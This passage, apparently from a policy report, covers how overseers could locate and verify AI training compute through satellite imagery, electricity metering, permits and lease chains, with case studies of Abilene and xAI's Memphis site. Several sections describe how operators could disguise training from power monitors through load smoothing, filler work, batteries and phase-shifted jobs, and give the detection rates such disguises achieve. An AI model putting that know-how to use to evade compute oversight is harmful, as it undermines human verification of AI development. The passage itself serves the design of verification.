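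Khazna's next claim was less accurate. On 21 April 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". By then it had moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, which fits the images much better than the original date.

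Satellite and aerial images would help an overseer identify speculative projects in connection queues. If the land is still a field six months before the date on the ramp schedule, the overseer can safely ignore that date. Permits can also be out of date, since a company can change its plans after getting one. Epoch AI found that Microsoft had paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025.

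Images become less informative once a building is finished, because a completed hall looks much the same whether its computers are training a model, answering chatbot questions or waiting for repairs. Parked cars show only that staff are probably on site. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to work out whether a data centre is operating. It also says that average consumption is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, but an analyst cannot narrow that range for a particular site by looking at its roof.

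Satellite and aerial images do not show who uses a data center, and AI developers' rental contracts often keep the location secret. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes Google DeepMind only as a "speculative" user, even though Google owns both the building and the chips.

### How much of the world's AI computing researchers have located

The 15 per cent coverage figure that Koopmanschap and Barten cited in July 2026 dates from November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The dataset has since grown, and on 6 November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it covered 45 per cent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 78 per cent. The 96 sites in one version of the dataset have a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts.

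The share roughly tripled within a year, even though chip makers kept delivering more chips. This suggests that the earlier figure mostly reflected how long the researchers had been looking. They also left out many sites on purpose. They concentrate on the United States and the largest sites and, with some exceptions, include only data centres that opened in 2024 or later.

The wide confidence interval matters to an overseer because the dataset could miss more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power at the lower end, or less than a quarter at the upper end. The coverage figure depends on estimates of both the computing power at each site and the world total, so it contains errors from both.

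Of the roughly 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI had not traced to a particular company, Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, including smaller companies that Epoch AI knows about and owners it does not. The chips in this second group would need roughly 3.9 to 5.7 gigawatts at peak, depending on the chip generation. That much equipment would be very hard to miss at a single site, but it could be divided among about 400 to 600 buildings of 10 MW each.

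### Why small sites are harder to find

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones. They cite 2025 work by Clymer for this limit. Small data centres are harder to identify because cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from other buildings, and small ones need much less of it.

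The noise report in the earlier example listed 60 chillers for about 100 MW of computing equipment, and few other buildings have that many. With chillers of the same size, a 10 MW site needs five or six, and a 2 MW site needs one or two. Hospitals, large offices and cold stores can have as many, so an analyst who sees them on a roof learns little about what is inside. The Federation of American Scientists points out that smaller data centres may also occupy part of an existing building in a city. The small fans on air-cooled chillers can usually be told apart only in images with pixels smaller than 30 centimetres.

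Checking every building would produce many false alarms, even with an accurate computer program. OpenStreetMap, a public mapping project, has outlines of more than 64 million buildings in the United States. If a program wrongly identified one in a thousand as a data centre, it would raise more than 64,000 false alarms. By one industry count, 1,163 US data centres were operating in 2025, so inspectors would have to visit about 55 wrong buildings for each right one. Excluding buildings that have small roofs or are far from a substation would work well in a search for large sites, but might remove the very buildings inspectors were looking for in a search for small ones.

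The 10 MW limit should be treated as approximate, because it takes a large sample to show that a method is reliable. If a program finds all ten large sites in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. If it finds 30 out of 30, the upper limit falls to about 10 per cent, and lowering it to 1 per cent takes about 300 sites without a miss. The test sites must also be similar to the ones an overseer is looking for, but researchers can test a program only on data centres they already know about, and those may be the easiest to recognise.

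A data centre's design, as well as its size, affects what can be learned from overhead images. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own Trainium chips. Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover these buildings, although Epoch's researchers can sometimes recognise them by their shape. The researchers expect the design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

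A 10 MW detection limit suits a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP better than one of 10²⁵ FLOP. At 1.15 kW per H100-equivalent, a 10 MW site would need about 11 months for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so satellites could probably find most single sites capable of completing one in a practical time. The same site would need only 33 days for 10²⁵ FLOP. The 20 small sites that share a training run in Scher and Thiergart's example would all be below the limit. This is one reason plans for international verification, such as *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

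### The Harvard-led count of large American sites

Researchers can also use images to check an existing list of data centres. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, did this for the estimate of 82 terawatt-hours a year mentioned earlier. They bought a list of 675 large US sites from Baxtel, a data-centre information company, and matched each address to a building outline. They then searched aerial images for large uniform buildings and electrical equipment, and kept 403 sites.

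The other 272 may well be real data centres, since some images were out of date, some addresses pointed to a different building on the campus, and some sites were too new to appear on the map. In the university press release *New Research Reveals Electricity Consumption and Carbon Emissions Behind Hyperscale Data Centers*, Brownstein says the team used satellite imagery to build the list, but according to the preprint, Baxtel supplied the candidates and the team used the images to confirm them. The study is therefore little guide to how many unknown sites a satellite search would find.

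Baxtel also supplied the power capacity of 397 of the 403 sites. For the other six, the researchers trained a model to predict capacity from floor area, climate and grid region. In one test on sites left out of its training data, the predictions were off by about 8 MW on average. Sites in the study averaged 39.9 MW, so floor area is a useful but rough guide to capacity.

A typical site had about 1.6 kW of capacity per square metre, so a building of 20,000 square metres would have about 32 MW. In the largest climate group, the middle half of the sites ranged from about 1.2 to 2.1 kW per square metre, which would put the same building between 23 and 42 MW. Newer AI buildings can have considerably more capacity per square metre than older cloud facilities, so an analyst who used the average could underestimate their capacity.

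To estimate electricity use, the researchers multiplied each site's capacity by the hours in a year and by a load factor, the average share of capacity that the site draws. They had no meter readings and tried several load factors. A factor of 0.58 gave the central estimate, 0.48 gave 68 terawatt-hours, and 0.70 gave 99 terawatt-hours.

In Connecticut Public's *Data center climate emissions are worse than previously thought, Harvard study finds* (2026), Guidi called the result "a floor estimate" because the study left out many sites. The preprint does not call the total a lower bound, because the assumed load factor could be too high, which might offset the missing sites.

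Nature Sustainability published the study on 16 November 2026. The electricity figures are the same as in the June preprint, but the central estimate of carbon emissions fell from about 45 million tonnes to 25.7 million. Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 Terawatts of electricity* gives the published carbon intensity as 314 grams per kilowatt-hour, compared with 545 in the preprint. The change concerns power plant emissions, so it does not affect what the study shows about computing.

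The main weakness for AI oversight is that the researchers could not separate AI data centres from other large ones. Companies do not publish what their computers are doing, and the images do not show it. The data also end in April 2025. Guidi told CBS News (*Largest data centers in the U.S. use as much electricity*) that more than twice as many large sites now operate in the US, with another 2,000 planned or under development.

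The method has one advantage over utility records. It starts from the building's capacity, so it counts a site's electricity use even if a power plant on the property supplies part of it.

### The turbines in Memphis

xAI's first Colossus data centre, in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how much a grid record can leave out. In July 2024 the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, published an annotated satellite image of the site. It marked an existing substation that could supply 8 MW and a future one for 150 MW. In May 2025 the utility announced that xAI was receiving 150 MW in total and had requested another 150 MW, which it expected to supply that autumn.

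The Federation of American Scientists gives the facility's size as 200,000 AI chips. If they were all H100s, they would need about 340 MW at peak, and 150 MW could run only about 88,000 of them. An analyst who had only the utility's figure for May 2025 could have underestimated the eventual size of the site by more than half.

xAI had installed gas turbines to generate its own electricity. By the Federation's account, it was offered permits in 2024 for 15 temporary turbines. In spring 2025 an aircraft flew over the site for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group, and aerial photographs showed 35. The difference of 20 matches the number that ARI says xAI ran without permits.

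After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines. In July 2025 it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from 19 October shows 12, which suggests the company was within its limit at the time.

Establishing the discrepancy took both the permit, which gave the number of turbines xAI was allowed, and the photographs, which showed the other 20. The Federation argues that satellite images could have revealed the same thing, since the exhaust stacks and air inlets of large turbines are visible from above. But somebody still had to suspect a problem and pay for a picture. The law center did so because of air pollution, and the outcome was a limit on turbines, with no condition on what xAI could compute.

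Observers can also estimate the capacity of unknown equipment by comparing it with known equipment. A third substation at the site was about the same size as the 150 MW substation, so the Federation inferred a similar capacity. This agreed with the additional 150 MW the utility had announced. Estimates from the cooling equipment were much less precise, ranging from about 200 to 500 MW for a site with a published capacity of 300 MW.

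### How much computing may run on its own power

Companies that want to open data centres quickly are increasingly using on-site generators, Dominici told Connecticut Public, although she did not say what share of new data centres use them. Cleanview reports from permit documents that the on-site gas turbine plant at Abilene has an initial capacity of 360 MW, and from its analysis of satellite images that the plant took 13 months to build.

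That is about 31 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate for the whole site. Crusoe says the data centre draws mainly on the Texas grid, so the turbines probably supply a smaller share of its annual electricity use. Cleanview calls the plant one of the largest of its kind in the country, so it is a poor guide to the average project.

If on-site generation supplied 10 per cent of the 37,675 MW that NERC expected data centres to add nationally by the end of 2027, about 3.8 gigawatts would not appear in readings of grid electricity, enough for 2.2 million H100s at peak. If the share were 31 per cent, as at Abilene, the gap would be about 11.5 gigawatts. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, and the true share could fall outside this range.

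Some of the gap should be temporary. Epoch AI expects almost every data centre to connect to the grid eventually, even if it uses its own power plant to open sooner. An overseer who relies on grid records would therefore be most likely to underestimate a site in its first years.

Several other records can help to fill the gap:

- **Air permits.** These cover gas turbines that provide the main supply as well as backup generators.
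- **Gas connections.** A large plant needs a pipeline connection and a supply contract, and the supplier measures the gas it delivers.
- **Building permits and tax agreements.** These can identify the owner and the number of buildings. Epoch AI used a tax agreement to study Crusoe's Goodnight data centre in Texas.
- **The power plant's own connection file.** Under FERC's rules for loads sited with a power plant, this may describe the data centre as well.

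Gas deliveries may be the most useful of these once the site is running, because they show how much fuel the plant burns rather than how much it could burn. A plant that converts 40 per cent of the energy in its gas into electricity generates about 100 MW when it burns gas at a rate of 250 MW. Adding that to the utility's meter reading gives a much better estimate of what the site consumes, provided the plant does not sell any of its output. But the gas supplier's records, like the utility's, are usually confidential.

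## What measurements of electrical load show

Electricity data can show some things about a finished data hall that overhead images cannot. Training, inference (running a trained model to answer requests) and ordinary cloud work draw power in different patterns. But most of the difference appears from second to second, and utility billing meters take readings far less often than that.

### Why thousands of chips draw power in step

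During a training run, the chips alternate between calculating corrections to the model and pooling them, and none can start the next step until the slowest has finished. A chip runs near its maximum power while calculating, but its power can fall almost to the idle level during pooling because it is mostly waiting for data.

In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia use production data to describe this cycle. Their main trace shows racks of H100 servers during a large training job, but the text does not give the number of machines or the sampling rate. The swings occurred mostly at 0.2 to 3 cycles a second. They write that the load of one data centre can swing by tens of megawatts in extreme cases.

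*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates a swing of 66.7 MW for 100,000 H100s, assuming that each chip drops from 700 watts to about 100 and that power supplies are 90 per cent efficient. On the same assumptions, the hypothetical 100 MW data centre, with about 59,000 H100s, would swing by 39 MW. That estimate is probably too high for many jobs. The simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) use a drop of about 30 per cent, which would make the data centre's swing about 14 MW.

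Grid engineers care about these swings because some natural frequencies of power plants and long transmission lines fall in the same range. NERC documented a January 2019 case in which a faulty power plant in Florida set off an oscillation that stopped only when the plant went out of service. The plant's output swung by roughly 200 MW, and Choukse and colleagues warn that large training jobs could cause larger swings.

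Inference draws power less regularly than training. Requests arrive at random times and need different amounts of work, so peaks on some servers partly offset dips on others. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training left about 3 per cent of the power supply spare and inference left about 21 per cent. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) also reports that inference does not create similar patterns across a facility.

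Training pauses for checkpoints, when the system saves a copy of the model so that a failure won't destroy weeks of work. In a trace published in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), chip power is steady during training and drops quickly at each save. Failures should produce drops that are less regular and last until the job restarts from the last checkpoint. According to *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), if one chip slows down without failing, the others wait for it and their power falls too.

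### What each kind of meter can show

| Meter | Typical resolution | Question it can answer | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly bill | One total, often with the month's highest demand | How much energy did the site use? | When and for what |
| Interval meter | 5 to 60 minutes | Did a long, steady load begin or end? | The training cycle |
| Fast site meter | At least two readings a second | Does the load have a training-like cycle? | Which computers produce it |
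| Fault recorder | Thousands of readings a second, usually only around a disturbance | How did the site react to a fault? | Most normal operation |
| Rack sensor | A few seconds | Which racks are busy? | The training cycle, if it averages over a second or more |
| Probe on a chip's power cable | Thousands to millions of readings a second | What kind of work is this chip doing? | The rest of the site |

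At hourly resolution, training resembles a large, steady industrial load, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), while inference follows users' requests. An analyst could therefore see from an interval meter that a site ran at full load for 90 days and then stopped, a pattern consistent with a training run. A busy inference site might look the same, and a company could fill the gap between two training runs with inference.

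Interval meters also average out the pauses. Suppose a 100 MW site drops to 40 MW for 30 seconds while it saves a checkpoint. A 15-minute reading would fall by only 2 MW, which an analyst could mistake for a change in cooling. A failure that stopped the job for an hour would be obvious in the readings, but it could look like an hour of maintenance at a factory.

The fault recorders described in NERC's August drafts would be fast enough to capture the training cycle, but a recording of a few seconds contains only a few cycles. Part of the site may also have just switched to backup power, as happened in Virginia in July 2026.

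In their simulations, Kimpson and colleagues found that a site meter needs to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, they detected only 33 per cent of training runs. Phasor measurement units, which transmission companies already have at many substations, usually report 30 or more times a second, so suitable equipment exists. A utility would still need a reason to keep the data for this purpose.

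Even an operator's own sensors may be too slow. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* describes a site with about 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. The power supply in each rack takes a reading every tenth of a second, but the system averages the readings over a second and logs them only every few seconds. In the simulations, averaging over one second alone cut detection to 32 per cent. The rack readings were also consistently too high. The sensors on the electrical panels were more accurate, but they measured several racks together.

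### Experiments on real chips

Three studies published in 2026 tested whether measurements from real chips can distinguish training from other work. They reported high accuracy, but none measured more than a few chips at once.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to detect AI training from nine built-in readings on Nvidia chips, sampled once a second. Power is one of the nine, alongside temperature, memory use and data traffic, so the study does not show how well electricity data alone could detect training. They carried out 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, with at most eight chips working together. Their classifier separated training from other work, including chatbots, scientific simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining, with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It wrongly labelled about 3 per cent of the other work as training.

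The classifier's accuracy usually stayed above 90 per cent when the researchers trained it on one type of data-centre chip and tested it on another. When they trained it on consumer graphics cards, its accuracy on data-centre chips often fell below 50 per cent. Much of the work ran on rented cloud machines, which makes this the closest of the three studies to ordinary conditions, but the researchers chose the workloads themselves. The readings also pass through software that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could falsify them.

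A separate sensor avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. When tested on language models that were not in its training data, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power at the end of each step, during the update to the weights, which depends more on memory than on arithmetic. Reducing the sampling rate 256-fold, to about 39,000 readings a second, made little difference, but that is still far more than any billing meter takes.

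Both teams also tried to disguise training as something else. For the hardest disguise, the detection rate fell to 43 per cent in Rahman and Tajdari's study and to 48 to 88 per cent in Gargiulo and Kulp's. An additional test raised Gargiulo and Kulp's rate to at least 98 per cent. The disguises in their study slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so a developer using them would need more chips or more time.

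Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took a different approach that needs no examples of forbidden training. The verifier first records the work the operator has declared, then flags anything that looks different. Kimpson collected 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. On the test day, the monitor caught all 188 bursts of hidden training that counted towards the result, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

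The method works only if the reference is complete and recorded honestly. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle. That failure is obvious, but if an operator trains a model while the verifier is recording the reference, the monitor may later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. The verifier can test the monitor by running known training, but this does not expose every corrupted reference.

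Kimpson and colleagues trained a model with 168 million weights, tiny by frontier standards, on one A100, an older Nvidia chip. They found that the training cycle changed the power by only a few watts. The large swings that a site meter might detect come from synchronising many chips, which have to wait for one another, so an experiment on one chip cannot test detection by site meter.

### Looking for training from a site meter

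Kimpson and colleagues used simulations because facility-scale measurements are proprietary. Their method divides a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures the strength of each frequency in each piece. It then searches for one strong frequency that lasts throughout the recording, even if it drifts. The frequency drifts in real training runs because chips overheat, network links become congested and one slow machine delays the rest.

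The method found at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs when the alarm was set to give false positives in 1 per cent of five-minute recordings. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency found 98 per cent of perfectly regular runs but only 23 per cent of runs whose cycle drifted moderately. Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways of hiding the cycle. The most effective one escaped detection in about 13 per cent of runs after a day. In a small training experiment, using it required 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result.

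These figures may not hold at a real data centre. The model of training power is based on published measurements, but the researchers built the model of inference power themselves and have not checked it against real traces. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, the method would raise more false alarms. They plan a test with many chips and an external meter. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a public collection of power traces from fine-tuning and inference, should help others build better models, though according to its introduction such data remain limited.

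None of these methods has yet identified a training run at a working data centre from the outside.

### Smelters, mines and other false alarms

Five of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare list power monitoring as a way to find hidden sites. A search using ordinary interval data would also pick up smelters, chip factories and the 137 known US cryptocurrency mines, whose load is just as steady.

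A regulator with access to connection files could quickly exclude a known smelter. A cryptocurrency mine is harder to exclude because it is also a building full of computers, and it could switch from mining to AI without much change in its monthly electricity bill. A meter that takes frequent readings should help, since mining chips work independently and do not need to pause together. The training data for Rahman and Tajdari's classifier included 36 mining runs, but the classifier also used readings of memory use and data traffic, which a utility does not have.

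More frequent measurement makes some factories look more like AI training. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) quotes an official at Texas RE, the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas, who compared AI data centres to steel mills because both have "very fast, very large ramps". A steel furnace probably lacks the regular cycle that Kimpson and colleagues' method detects, but their examples of misleading loads are all computing equipment and its power controls, not factories.

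Some inference could also trigger the alarm. For example, companies run large batches of requests overnight, and these can repeat the same operations in step. The alarm detects a regular cycle in the load, so an inspector would still have to find out what causes it. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a verifier could keep a list of known harmless cycles for each site, although an operator who knew the list could try to hide training among those cycles.

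As in a satellite search, many alarms would be false because most sites do not train large models. Suppose 50 of the roughly 1,400 sites in the planned federal energy survey do. A classifier with the same error rates for whole sites as Rahman and Tajdari's has for individual runs would correctly flag 49 of the 50 but also wrongly flag about 41 other sites, so nearly half the inspections would be wasted.

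Repeated testing adds to the problem. If a site's meter gave a false alarm in 1 per cent of five-minute recordings, it would do so nearly three times a day, and 1,400 such sites would produce about 4,000 false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine each day's recordings and use a stricter limit of one false alarm per thousand site-days. Across 1,400 sites, that would mean one or two false alarms a day, few enough to follow up by phone but expensive if each one requires a visit.

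One false alarm every 8.8 hours is tolerable from a probe on a single chip, but probes on 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 an hour. A verifier could ignore most of these, because a large training run should set off thousands of probes at once.

A site may also have permission to train small models, in which case detecting a training cycle does not show whether the site has exceeded that permission. The inspector would need to know the size of the run, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that total energy use gives only a loose upper bound on hidden computation.

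### How smoothing for the grid removes evidence

Utilities would prefer that AI training not cause swings in a data centre's electrical load. Sudden swings can cause voltage spikes and sags for other customers, according to Nvidia, and some utilities limit how fast or how far a load may vary. Data-centre operators have three main ways to comply with these limits.

One way to smooth the power draw of AI training is to give the chips filler work whenever their power drops. Choukse and colleagues built a system that does this and reduces training performance by less than 5 per cent. A similar system on the GB200 cluster reduced performance by less than 3 per cent and, according to *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, completely removed the power pulses caused by training. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes another software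 system, which the company tested on real training jobs.

Chips can also keep their own power use above a set floor. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, a floor at 90 per cent of the chip's rated power increased energy use by 10.5 per cent. Oracle says this feature lasts only one to two years, depending on use, while Choukse and colleagues expect it to last a reasonable time relative to a chip's usual five-year life. If Oracle is right, operators will rely more on software and batteries.

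Batteries and similar storage devices charge during the low-power phase and discharge during the high-power phase. They waste much less energy than filler work, and Choukse and colleagues recommend putting them in the racks. Measured on the grid side of the battery, a training run's load could then look like the steady load of a smelter.

Operators can install any of these for sound engineering reasons, so an overseer could not treat a flat load as suspicious. But smoothing that meets a utility's requirements may still leave traces of the cycle. Choukse and colleagues give the example of a 100 MW job that a utility allows to vary by 10 MW. A swing of several megawatts would be within that limit but might still be visible to a sensitive meter.

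A verifier can get around a battery by placing a meter between it and the chips. A meter on the battery would also work, because the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training. Both arrangements need access to the site, and if the battery is inside the rack, the meter has to be there too. Moving the meter doesn't help against filler work, which flattens the chip's own power draw. Filler work also makes annual energy figures harder to interpret, because the meter counts it along with useful computing.

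Grid regulators and AI overseers therefore want different things from the same equipment. A rule could satisfy both by letting operators smooth their load if they keep a record of their power draw before smoothing. NERC's drafts do not include this requirement.

### Several workloads behind one meter

A site meter records the total load of everything behind it. In a building with a training cluster, a chatbot service and a bank's servers, the chatbot and the bank add irregular variation to the training cycle. The training may still be detectable. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, the method found the main training run even when that run used only a fifth of the computing power.

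Several training runs can hide one another more effectively. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes delaying the start of some jobs by a few seconds, so that peaks in one job's power use coincide with troughs in another's. This is meant to protect the grid without buying batteries, and the delay hardly matters in a job that lasts hours. The swings would cancel out completely only if they matched in rhythm and size, which is unlikely to last long, but partial cancellation would still make the total load harder to interpret.

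A verifier who found the cycle would not know which customer caused it. The utility normally has one account for the building, so the verifier would need readings from the operator's meters for each hall or customer, and the operator would have to say which customer each meter covers.

### Trade secrets and privacy

AI developers have good reasons to object to detailed metering. A competitor could use even interval data to work out when a company started a long training run, how often it failed and when it ended, perhaps months before the model's release. More frequent measurements reveal more. In *Exploiting HDMI and USB Ports for GPU Side-Channel Insights* (2024), researchers used power readings from a computer's HDMI and USB ports to identify the family of neural network running on its graphics chip. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals to recover parts of a model's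 design and weights. They also cite work that reconstructed users' text from the internal routing of one type of model, so customers' privacy could be at risk as well as trade secrets.

These attacks are a stronger objection to probes on chips than to a meter for the whole site. A meter that takes two readings a second is too slow to capture the rapid signals that reveal a model's internal operations, but in the simulations it was fast enough to detect training. An overseer who wants to know only whether a site is training a model could therefore use the slower meter, which would reveal much less about the model.

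Rahman and Tajdari's readings contain no weights, training data or code, which is their answer to the privacy objection. But the readings still reveal what kind of work a customer is doing, and some customers would consider that confidential. A cloud company might have to change its contracts before it could pass the results to a regulator.

The overseer could also keep the raw measurements at the data centre, where a sealed device would analyse them and send out only an alarm or a daily confirmation that it found no training cycle. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends using this kind of confidential analysis, vetting the sensors thoroughly and monitoring only large-scale computing. It also suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that one government could not use the system to shut down a rival's data centre.

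Mistakes are harder to correct if the device sends out only the alarm. An operator wrongly accused of training, or a regulator who suspected that the device had missed something, would want an expert to examine the load trace. The rules could allow both sides to open the trace for the disputed hours and require the device to delete the rest after a fixed period. The rules would also have to set that period, and a training run may last for months before anyone has a reason to question it.

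## How colocation and multi-tenant sites hide the user

An electricity meter outside a data centre might one day detect a training run, but it could not show which company was responsible. The utility's customer, the owner of the chips and the AI developer can be three separate companies. Leases and cloud contracts link them, but the companies do not normally have to publish these documents or give them to a planning authority.

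### Five ways to rent computing

In the simplest arrangement, a developer constructs a building and leases all of it to one tenant, often for ten years or more. The tenant installs its own computers or has a cloud company install them. In wholesale colocation, an operator divides the building and rents whole halls to a few tenants. In retail colocation, a tenant rents a locked cage, a cabinet or part of a cabinet, and a building can have hundreds of tenants.

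A cloud customer rents the machines as well as the space and may never learn which building they are in. Some companies rent thousands of chips from a cloud provider on a long contract and rent them out again in smaller blocks.

The table shows the usual division of roles, although individual contracts differ.

| Arrangement | Signs the grid agreement | Owns the chips | Knows the workload | Can stop it, apart from the utility |
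|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building leased whole to one tenant | Developer or landlord, sometimes the tenant | Tenant or its cloud supplier | Tenant | Tenant, or the landlord by cutting power to the building |
| Wholesale colocation | Site operator | Each tenant | Each tenant | Tenant, or the operator hall by hall |
| Retail colocation | Site operator | Each tenant | Each tenant | Tenant, or the operator cabinet by cabinet |
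| Cloud rental | Provider or its landlord | Provider | Customer, and the provider in part | Customer, or the provider account by account |
| Resold cloud capacity | Original provider or its landlord | Original provider | Final customer, and the reseller in part | Customer or reseller, or the original provider by cutting off the reseller |

The companies with the most precise control over computing are often the furthest from the grid connection. A utility can usually disconnect only the whole site, whereas a cloud provider can suspend one account and leave the rest running. But an overseer using grid records would find the utility's customer, who may be several contracts away from the cloud provider.

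### The chain of companies at Abilene

The companies behind the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, have published enough to reconstruct most of the chain. Crusoe (2024) announced in July 2024 that it was building a 200 MW data centre on the Lancium Clean Campus, a project of the energy technology company Lancium. Crusoe's law firm, Norton Rose Fulbright, negotiated a ground lease for the site, an arrangement that lets a company put its own buildings on rented land. According to Crusoe (2025), the plan had grown by March 2025 to eight buildings and 1.2 GW, and Crusoe was designing and building all of it. Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them.

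The chain was originally going to be longer. Raffetto (2025), in *Crusoe Begins Second Phase of Abilene Data Center, Adding Six Buildings*, reports that Oracle was going to lease the site and sublet it to Microsoft for OpenAI to use. Under that plan, an investigator who found Oracle's lease would still have been two contracts away from the user. The plan changed after the Stargate announcement in January 2025.

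The public statements don't identify the company that signed the grid connection agreement. Cleanview quotes Crusoe as saying that the data centre connects directly to the ERCOT grid, but the signatory could be Lancium, Crusoe or a project company, and the connection file is confidential.

Air permits are public and contain several names. The Texas Tribune reports that in 2024 the developers got minor permits for 10 gas turbines and 62 backup diesel generators. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used* reports that Texas lets data centres use such permits without public notice. A neighbour told Floodlight that she found out about OpenAI's plans only after construction had started next to her ranch.

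The site appears in state files as Longhorn Data Center. In *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center*, Meszaros (2025) sent the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) the forms for transferring a draft operating permit from the previous applicant, Abilene DC 1, LLC, to the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association. The forms give the site's main business as "Electricity generation for data center" and mark the association as unaffiliated with the previous owner. But the association's responsible official has a Crusoe email address, and its authorised representative works for Crusoe.

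TCEQ's draft *Federal Operating Permit* requires the association to keep its records at the Denver address that Abilene DC 1 shares with Crusoe Energy Systems LLC. Crusoe is the applicant for another permit at the same coordinates, according to TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application*. Another TCEQ notice lists the association as the applicant for permission to burn diesel in five of the turbines for up to 200 hours a year.

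| Company | Role at Abilene | Named in the permit transfer forms |
|---|---|---|
| Lancium | Campus on which the site stands | No |
| Crusoe | Designs and builds the data centre | Yes, as employer of the contacts |
| Abilene DC 1, LLC | Previous permit applicant | Yes |
| Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association | New permit applicant | Yes |
| Oracle | Owns the chips | No |
| OpenAI | Uses the chips | No |

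The names "OpenAI", "Oracle" and "Stargate" do not appear in these forms. The coordinates in the forms are more useful, because an analyst can compare them with a satellite image. Global Energy Monitor's *Longhorn Data Center power station* links the site to Stargate by citing state permit files alongside news reports about the campus.

Abilene is an unusually easy case because President Trump announced Stargate himself and the companies involved wanted publicity. The public still doesn't know who the tenant is at the Beacon Point campus in Nueces County, Texas, which has approval for up to a gigawatt. In May 2026, the developer, Hut 8, announced a 15-year lease worth at least $9.8 billion and described its customer only as a "high-investment-grade company", according to Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026). If the tenant used a full gigawatt as efficiently as Abilene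 does, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under four days.

### A building with hundreds of tenants

A retail colocation site hides many more tenants, but each usually has much less computing power. For example, a site might have a 20 MW grid connection, 200 tenants and a metered load of 12 MW. The average tenant would account for 60 kW, including its share of the cooling, but the utility would have only one customer and one meter reading, so it couldn't tell whether a particular tenant uses 5 kW or 2 MW.

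Suppose one tenant adds AI servers that need 1 MW, including cooling, so the site's load rises to 13 MW. The utility would see the same increase if about 17 average tenants had moved in. Hot weather could also cause part of such an increase, because the chillers would work harder.

The operator knows more about its tenants' power use, because it charges them for it. Some operators meter each tenant's circuits. Others charge a fixed price for a circuit of a given size, so they know the most a tenant could draw but perhaps not how much it actually draws. A tenant that asks for much larger circuits than its neighbours, or for liquid cooling, is probably installing AI chips or other very power-dense equipment.

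At 1.15 kW per H100-equivalent, the tenant with 1 MW would have about 870 H100-equivalents and need about 11 months to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. An overseer looking for frontier training could therefore ignore most retail tenants. The exception would be an AI developer that rented space under several company names or in many buildings at once.

Wholesale colocation is a bigger problem for an overseer. A single tenant with a 20 MW hall could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five and a half months. If the building has five such halls, the utility may see only their combined load, and the planning file may name only the operator.

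### How much capacity companies lease

The leased share of AI computing is hard to establish because companies choose which leases to announce and often don't name the tenant, but figures from individual developers show that the amounts are large. In June 2026 Crusoe said it had contracts for 4.9 gigawatts of data centres, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe набрала контрактов почти на 5 ГВт ИИ ЦОД* (2026), a Russian report based on Bloomberg's coverage. At Abilene's ratio of power to computing, that would be enough for about 4.3 million H100-equivalents.

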